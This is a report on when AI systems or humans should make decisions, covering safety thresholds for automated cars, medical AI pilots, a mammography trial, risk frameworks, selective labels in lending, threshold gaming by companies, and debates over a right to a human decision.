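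In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves modelled what would happen if the United States allowed automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In most scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, perhaps hundreds of thousands in the long run. They reasoned that people die in ordinary crashes during the wait, and that developers learn how to improve the cars once they are in use.

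The proposal is unusually clear about when the machine should take over from the person. But it depends on assumptions about how fast the technology improves and spreads, and it leaves out the possibility that a few hundred early deaths would turn the public against automated cars. It also requires the same measurement as the European limit. A regulator has to know that a car is 10 percent safer, and establishing such a small difference takes even more driving than establishing a large one.

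### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor for patients with chronic conditions. The system first asks about symptoms and side effects and checks the patient's history. It covers roughly 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances such as strong painkillers. State officials waived the rules that would have prevented the pilot.

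A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system may renew medicines in that class by itself, but it still passes a case to a physician when it is uncertain.

A trial period tests the system on the patients it will actually serve, but 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no dangerous renewal among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, that would be 120 dangerous ones. To bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand, the physicians would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

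The count alone also doesn't set a limit on disagreements. Someone has to decide whether the system moves on after 249 agreements and one serious mistake. The answer should depend on the medicine, because the wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, which is far worse than an unnecessary month of a mild allergy drug.

Agreement with the system also doesn't prove much if automation bias leads the physicians to approve whatever it recommends. Utah would learn more from the first 250 cases if the physicians decided each one before seeing the recommendation.

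### One radiologist or two?

The MASAI trial in Sweden used a risk-score threshold to decide whether one or two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. Swedish screening programmes normally use two for every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The scale is designed to put about a tenth of women at each score, so the second radiologist read images only from the tenth or so at highest risk.

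The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists without AI. They published the results on workload and detection in 2025, and those on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in early 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, and they are the best available sign of what the screening missed.

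| | With the AI score | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a randomised trial with patients, the workload fell by 44 percent and detection rose by 29 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. Few other thresholds are supported by this kind of evidence.

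The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers would be no more than 20 percent higher with the AI score. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers can therefore say that the new arrangement is not much worse than the old one on this measure, but not yet that it prevents interval cancers.

Some of the additional cancers may also never have caused harm. With the AI score, radiologists found 270 invasive cancers, compared with 217 without it, and 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45. Some non-invasive cancers would never spread during a woman's lifetime, and treating those does not help her. But invasive cancers account for most of the increase, which is a good reason to think the extra detection is mostly useful.

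The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the threshold. The radiologists also saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas. The marks may have helped them find cancers they would otherwise have missed, regardless of the number of readers. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to give some radiologists the marks while keeping two readers for every exam.

The trial also tested only one cut-off, a score of 10, so it doesn't show that 10 is better than 9. The researchers had reason to choose 10, because earlier studies of such software had found cancers concentrated among the highest scores. Having two radiologists also read images with a score of 9 would roughly double the number of second readings and might find a few more cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many cancers there are among women with a score of 9 and what a radiologist's time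 costs.

In MASAI, a second radiologist read the images most likely to show cancer, including some for which the software's certainty was probably high, whereas the referral rule picks out the cases a model is least certain about. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports using a risk score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but not leaving low-scoring images to the software alone. That would need its own trial, with interval cancers among women whose images no radiologist had read as the main outcome.

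### Proposals based on risk

Several authors have proposed general rules linking the amount of human oversight to an AI system's risk. Of the two frameworks below, one ranks categories and the other produces a ratio from ratings that somebody has to supply. Neither contains a number that a bank could use to decide when an officer should take over. A third approach, borrowed from industrial safety, includes numbers, but they apply to the risk of death.

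Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate a system on two scales and combine the ratings in a matrix. Influence is how much weight the system's output has in the decision compared with other evidence. Consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, judged by the severity of the harm, its probability and whether anyone could detect the error in time.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
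|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

The framework calls for a human in command at high risk, a human in the loop at medium to medium-high risk, and a human on the loop at low to medium risk. Because "medium" falls under two kinds of oversight, the framework doesn't settle whether somebody must approve each output (in the loop) or only watch for anomalies (on the loop) in three of its nine boxes.

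Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approval typically requires a human in the loop, but their worked example rates a credit model as high in both influence and consequence and assigns it a human in command. This person is a loan officer who reviews the model's recommendations and makes the final decision. Most other writers would call her a human in the loop, and under the European Commission's definition, a human in command may never see an individual application. Two banks using the same matrix could therefore adopt different arrangements, or use different names for the same one.

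A more basic problem is that the matrix doesn't account for the person's error rate. It gives people more control as the consequences get worse, whether or not they decide better than the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest, for instance, that an automated car should need human confirmation or strict human authority for manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision. The consequences are severe, but a car that waits for its driver's confirmation before braking will have collisions it could have avoided. The matrix is useful for sorting a long list of systems by how urgently somebody should examine them, but not for predicting the results.

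In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object that the AI Act assigns systems to risk classes largely by technology and area of use, so that the risk seems settled in advance. They propose assessing concrete scenarios instead, with a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. The size of a risk then depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, how people respond, and how these factors interact.

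At the bank, the hazard might be that the model underrates people with irregular incomes, and the exposure is the number of such applicants. They are more vulnerable if no other lender will serve them. The bank's response could be an appeal that works within a week or one that takes six months. The same model would therefore pose a larger risk in a town with one bank than in a city with thirty, although the Act puts it in the same class in both places.

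Novelli and colleagues turn this into a judgment using a method from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which courts and scholars use to weigh constitutional principles against each other. In Alexy's Weight Formula, an assessor rates the interference with each principle as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), multiplies each rating by the importance of the principle and the certainty of the facts, and divides one product by the other. Suppose strict rules for the bank's model prevent a serious interference with applicants' right to equal treatment (4) but moderately interfere with the bank's freedom to do business (2). If everything else is equal, the ratio is 2 and the strict rules are justified. A result below 1 would favour the bank.

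The method therefore has a numerical threshold, but the 4 only restates the judgment that the discrimination is "serious". If a second assessor calls it moderate, the ratio falls to 1 and the formula gives no answer. The method makes the disagreement easier to locate, which is somewhat useful in a dispute between a company and an authority. It chooses the legal class a system belongs in, so a bank that accepts the result still has to work out which applications its officers should decide.

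Novelli and colleagues also compare the Act's risk classes with the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, which British law applies to dangerous industries. ALARP divides risks into three ranges. Risks in the top range are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Those in the middle are tolerable only if the organisation has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them, and those in the bottom range are so small that ordinary good practice is enough. Novelli and colleagues place the Act's prohibited systems in the top range and its high-risk and limited-risk systems in the middle.

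Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, an organisation may stop reducing a risk in the middle range when further effort would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. This is stricter than the break-even condition for review, under which a bank stops as soon as a measure costs more than it saves. Suppose a second reviewer costs €60,000 a year and prevents €30,000 of harm from wrongful refusals. The bank would not hire her under the break-even condition, but under ALARP it would have to explain why spending twice the value of the harm is grossly disproportionate. If the accepted limit were three times the value of the harm, the bank would have to hire her.

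In industrial safety, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The highest risk it considers tolerable is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. These figures transfer quite naturally to a surgical robot or a driverless bus. No regulator has agreed comparable figures for a wrongly refused loan or a job application that nobody read, and the AI Act requires only that the risk remaining after other measures be judged "acceptable". The principle of accepting some remaining risk has also met opposition within the EU. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over a version of it in workplace safety law, and lost in 2007 because it had failed to identify the legal standard that the British rule supposedly breached.

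One advantage of ALARP over the risk matrix is that it treats a human reviewer like any other safety measure. A reviewer is required if she reduces the risk at a cost that isn't grossly disproportionate. The officer who increases the number of errors from 100 to 115 would not normally meet this test, and the bank would have to spend the money on something else.

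## What can a numerical threshold not settle?

Most thresholds for choosing between a person and an algorithm depend on how often each is wrong. A bank can't fully measure this, because it only learns whether the people it lent to repaid. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is. An applicant may also want a person to hear her case for reasons unrelated to error rates.

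### The outcomes nobody sees

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so it faces the same selective labels problem as courts that decide on bail. (A "label" is the recorded outcome of a case.) In a hypothetical example, loan officers have approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and the bank wants to know whether a new model would have done better.

| Officers | Model | Applicants | What the bank knows |
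|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Would approve | 680 | 28 defaulted |
| Approved | Would refuse | 20 | 7 defaulted, 13 repaid |
| Refused | Would approve | 70 | Nothing |
| Refused | Would refuse | 230 | Nothing |

On the 20 applicants in the second row, the model makes 13 errors and the officers made 7. The last row doesn't affect the comparison, because both refuse those applicants. The result therefore depends on the 70 applicants whom only the model would approve, and the bank's records don't show whether they would have repaid. If all of them would have repaid, the model makes 64 fewer errors overall than the officers, and if all of them would have defaulted, it makes 76 more.

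D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlending company. Checking the software was easy where it was stricter than the loan officers but impossible where it was more lenient. A lender would need to check those more lenient decisions to know whether the software could safely widen access to credit.

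The bias from using data only on accepted customers can be large. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied small loans in Spain from a company that had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66 percent went bad, compared with 39 percent for customers the company had accepted in the usual way. In the researchers' simulation, data on accepted customers suggested that about 1.4 percent of the loans a scoring model approved would go bad, but the figure was about 21 percent when the model chose from a representative set of applicants.

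The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay, but it is expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans went bad, though the company would have made some of those anyway. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) limits the random approvals to applicants whose predictions are too uncertain to place them on either side of the cut-off, and stops when a fixed budget runs out. A bank could also start with a very small loan, as *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests. This costs less, but the evidence is weaker, since someone may repay €200 on time and still default on €10,000.

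Insurers have a similar problem. If they investigate only claims that already look suspicious, they can learn the wrong signs of fraud, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which recommends making the selection partly random. Courts have less room to experiment, because few people would accept releasing defendants at random to see who offends. The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided random releases by randomising only whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. D'Amour points out that combining data from both groups of cases narrows the range of possible results for the algorithm alone.

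Statistics can fill in some of what is missing. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the likely outcomes of refused applicants from existing scores. On the Spanish data, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Such estimates become less accurate when officers overrule the score for reasons they didn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for an algorithm's performance when the human decision-maker saw information missing from the data. An officer who notices such information therefore also makes the model harder to evaluate. The bank can reduce the problem by having her write down what she noticed.

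All of this is a reason to calculate with ranges, but not a reason to prefer people, since a bank whose officers decide every application still doesn't know how many good payers they refuse. If the officers do better at one end of the range and the model does better at the other, the bank doesn't yet know who should decide. A few hundred small exploratory loans may then help it more than a more precise threshold.

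### Old numbers and averages

A threshold that was right when the bank set it can also be wrong a year later. A recession, for example, could make a well-calibrated model overconfident, so that it decides files that should go to an officer. The bank would find out late, because defaults take months or years to appear.

A threshold can change the people it is applied to. In the simulated lending of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an applicant's credit score can change only after an approval, so someone the bank turns away this year has no new repayment record to show next year. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proves, for its own model of lending, that a lender that starts with biased data and learns only from the people it approves can end up with a cut-off that is too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

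Giving every threshold an expiry date and then measuring again is a good idea, but each new measurement is missing the same outcomes as the first.

A model can also meet an accuracy threshold on average while doing much worse for one group. Suppose the bank lets a model decide alone if it is at least 93 percent accurate. The model gets 864 of 900 local applicants right and 86 of 100 newcomers to the country. It passes because its overall accuracy is 95 percent, although it is wrong for about one in seven newcomers.

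The bank can calculate accuracy for each group, but the estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 100 newcomers, the model's true accuracy for them could plausibly be from about 78 to 92 percent. The recorded outcomes may also be biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that a measured gap between groups can come from biased labels, and that ordinary records often aren't enough to tell whether it does. If doctors tend to miss a disease in women, the records list those women as healthy, and a model that misses the same cases looks accurate. A hospital that suspects this needs specialists to re-examine some of the cases, and a threshold can't replace that review.

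### Who sets the price of a wrongful refusal?

Expected loss needs a number for each kind of error, and the bank naturally uses its own losses. With €500 for a lost customer and €5,000 for a bad loan, it should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 9 percent. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant €2,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Including her loss raises the cut-off to 2,500/7,500, or 33 percent. The data and the model are the same, yet everyone with a risk between 9 and 33 percent now gets a loan. (A default hurts the borrower too, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.)

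D'Amour notes that bad loans hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant. The applicant's loss is easy to overlook because it never appears in the bank's records, which show repayment only for loans the bank approved (the selective labels problem).

Some people object to weighing lives numerically at all. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites the ruling as an example of the idea, usually traced to Kant, that the state may not treat people as mere objects. On this view, even counting the lives saved on the ground would be a mistake.

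A loss table can't represent a right like that well. If violating the right has a finite loss, however large, enough small benefits will outweigh it. If the loss is infinite, and the officer and the model each have even a small chance of violating the right, both have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. A legislature can instead prohibit certain uses outright and allow thresholds only for the rest, as the AI Act does by banning some systems and regulating others.

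The best reply to the objection is that every rule implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, including the rule that a person always decides. In the earlier comparison, choosing the officer over the model meant 75 more wrongful refusals and ten fewer bad loans. A bank that insists on the officer is acting as if one bad loan were at least 7.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Criminal courts do something similar. Huq observes that by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, they tolerate some wrongful convictions.

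This reply refutes the idea that leaving decisions to people frees the law of responsibility for errors. It doesn't show that 7.5 is the right ratio, or that the bank should choose it. If anything, it supports publishing the ratio so that the people affected by the errors can object to it.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some reasons for wanting a person to decide have little to do with the number of errors. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgment can provide this, because algorithms work by generalising. Individual justice can conflict with consistency, since two people may judge the same facts differently.

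Any allocation threshold also distributes human attention unevenly. If a bank refers cases below 91.5 percent confidence to an officer, an applicant at 91 percent gets the officer's attention and one at 92 percent doesn't. That is efficient if the officer's only job is to catch errors. But if the bank owes everyone individual judgment, the threshold is a problem, because applicants get that judgment only if their data looks unusual enough. Binns calls this unevenness one of the two main challenges for systems that combine people and algorithms.

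People may also want reasons for a decision, and a human signature doesn't guarantee them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly reread a transcript in five minutes, so the claimant might receive well-written reasons that played no part in anyone's thinking.

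For reasons like these, some people have called for a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to appeal a machine's decision to a person, a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. Guidelines from the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others endorse some version of a right to a human decision. The paper also warns that the line between a human and an AI decision is often unclear.

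#### Huq's case against it

Huq starts with the most sympathetic example, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq then rejects, one by one, the possible grounds for a right to a human decision.

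- **Accuracy.** On tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer errors, and the law promises a system with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result in every case.
- **Participation and dignity.** Going before an official who is rushed or hostile can be more humiliating than filling in a form for a machine. Someone who hopes for mercy has no right to it.
- **Giving one's own side.** Human review can add more errors than it removes. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.
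- **Receiving reasons.** The state makes many decisions without giving any, and the designers of an algorithm build their reasons into it beforehand.
- **Individual treatment.** An algorithm can take in a great deal of individual information, and the state already relies on general patterns when it predicts, for instance in requiring seatbelts.
- **The power of those who own the machines.** This is a real concern, but scattered individuals exercising a right will hardly change it.

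Huq also considers a compromise in which people could appeal to a person only if the algorithm's score put them narrowly on the wrong side of a threshold. But money and education may predict appeals better than having a good case does, and the reviewer can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Half of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do a fifth of the others, which makes 50 deserving appeals and 180 undeserving ones. If the reviewer grants 60 percent of the deserving appeals and 15 percent of the undeserving ones, she corrects 30 errors and adds 27. She reviews 230 files, and the total number of errors falls by three. If she granted slightly more of the undeserving appeals, she would add more errors than she corrected.

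Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound data, meets its industry's standards and respects privacy, equality and due process. Huq would tell Taylor that what matters is whether the system used to judge her was flawed, and that fixing it helps everyone it misjudges.

This argument is convincing against a general right but weaker against a narrow one. Taylor's problem was an error of fact, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County showed that people can notice such errors when they have the records in front of them. A reviewer who grants appeals only on documentary proof of a mistake would let through far fewer undeserving cases than the reviewer in the example. The agency can also use appeals to find errors in its data, as Huq acknowledges. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accordingly propose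 an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system.

Huq's conclusion covers only decisions for which machines are suitable, and Huq excludes those with an ethical component. Whether a 19-year-old deserves leniency is one such decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, would extend the exception much further. They argue that decisions about people always involve special emotional and moral considerations, so poor human decision-making doesn't justify replacing people with machines.

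Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on both dignity and accuracy, but wants people to be more involved before, after and above the automated process, in framing and contesting it. This is close to institutional oversight, and has the advantage of not relying on a tired officer at the end of the process.

#### When automation is owed to people

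In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq. Lobel argues that if a machine does a job better than people do, those affected may have a right to have the machine do it, and the law may have to forbid human intervention. Lobel cites aviation as a precedent, where aircraft may fly with as little as 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

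Lobel complains that lawmakers list the faults of AI without asking whether people have the same faults. The comparison should cover performance, access, explainability, how easily someone can trace a failure, prospects for improvement, and liability. Debates about error rates most often miss access. Many people with old convictions have a legal right to clear their records but never apply. Software could clear every eligible record without waiting for an application. The law already defines who qualifies, so an official's judgment adds little, and requiring it mainly causes delays.

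Other examples in the essay are weaker. Lobel says that risk scores in criminal justice reduce overall racial bias, but in Virginia the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. A right to automation would also need its own threshold, because somebody has to show that the machine "outperforms" the person. Showing that again raises the problems of unseen outcomes and of deciding how serious each error is. Lobel's list also leaves out being heard.

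### Gaming the number

Once a number has legal consequences, companies have a reason to aim at the number itself. Suppose a regulator lets software decide alone if it gets at least 95 percent of 400 test cases right. Software with a true accuracy of 94 percent should fail, but it has nearly a one in four chance of passing by luck. If the provider prepares five equally accurate versions, tests each on fresh cases and submits the best, the chance that at least one passes is nearly three in four.

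The regulator could add a margin and require 97.5 percent on the test. The chance that any of the five versions would pass would then be less than 1 percent. But software that is truly 96.5 percent accurate, and so deserves to pass, would fail about five times in six. A larger test would let the regulator use a smaller margin, but it would cost more.

A margin does not stop a deployer from changing what counts as a case. If a person must decide every loan above €10,000, the bank can offer a customer two loans of €6,000. If the rule depends on the model's confidence, a provider can adjust the model to report higher confidence, which reduces referrals without improving the model's decisions. A bank that has to report the share of errors its overseers catch can test them on obvious ones. In Canada, a department whose score is near the line between two levels can gain the point it needs by consulting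 someone.

Under a duty to justify, the bank would instead have to explain in writing why the model decides some cases and a person decides others, and an authority could reject the explanation. A bank can easily split a loan in two to avoid a numerical threshold, but it would be embarrassing to defend doing so in a written explanation.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Anyone can check it quickly | Luck and tuning can carry a bad system over the line |
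| Number with a margin | Much harder to pass by luck | Fails some good systems, and can't stop a deployer from redefining the case |
| Duty to justify | Covers tricks that the rule's authors didn't foresee | Slow, less predictable, and only as good as the official who reads it |

A numerical threshold with a margin works for quantities that an independent body can test on cases the provider has never seen. The bank's definition of a case needs a justification, because no test result can show that the bank chose it honestly. Requiring only a justification would be a mistake, since a company with good lawyers can justify almost anything if it never has to commit to a figure.

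### When do people want a human to decide?

In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 adults in the United States about AI in hiring. Only 7 percent favoured letting AI make the final decision, and 71 percent opposed it. Letting AI review applications was less unpopular, with 28 percent in favour and 41 percent against. Yet 47 percent thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15 percent thought it would be worse. Many respondents evidently wanted a person to decide for some reason other than consistency.

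The survey took place only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. The research on hiring that Kaya and Bogers review is also mixed. In one study, online participants rated AI as fairer than people at judging job applications, but in another, applicants considered AI screening of CVs less fair. Employees in a third study thought AI would be fairer and more accurate than the average manager at evaluating their work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for human decisions may fade, and that people may eventually demand decisions by AI.

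Following public preferences can lead to worse outcomes. Lobel cites experiments in which patients would give up better care to have a human decide. Huq describes a model in Flint, Michigan, that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it and went back to human judgment, and found defective pipes far less often.

Surveys could be more useful to lawmakers if they included error rates. A pollster could tell respondents that an officer wrongly refuses 135 applicants in 1,000 and a model 60, then ask who should decide. Anyone who still chose the officer would be expressing a considered preference that a threshold based on errors alone would leave out.
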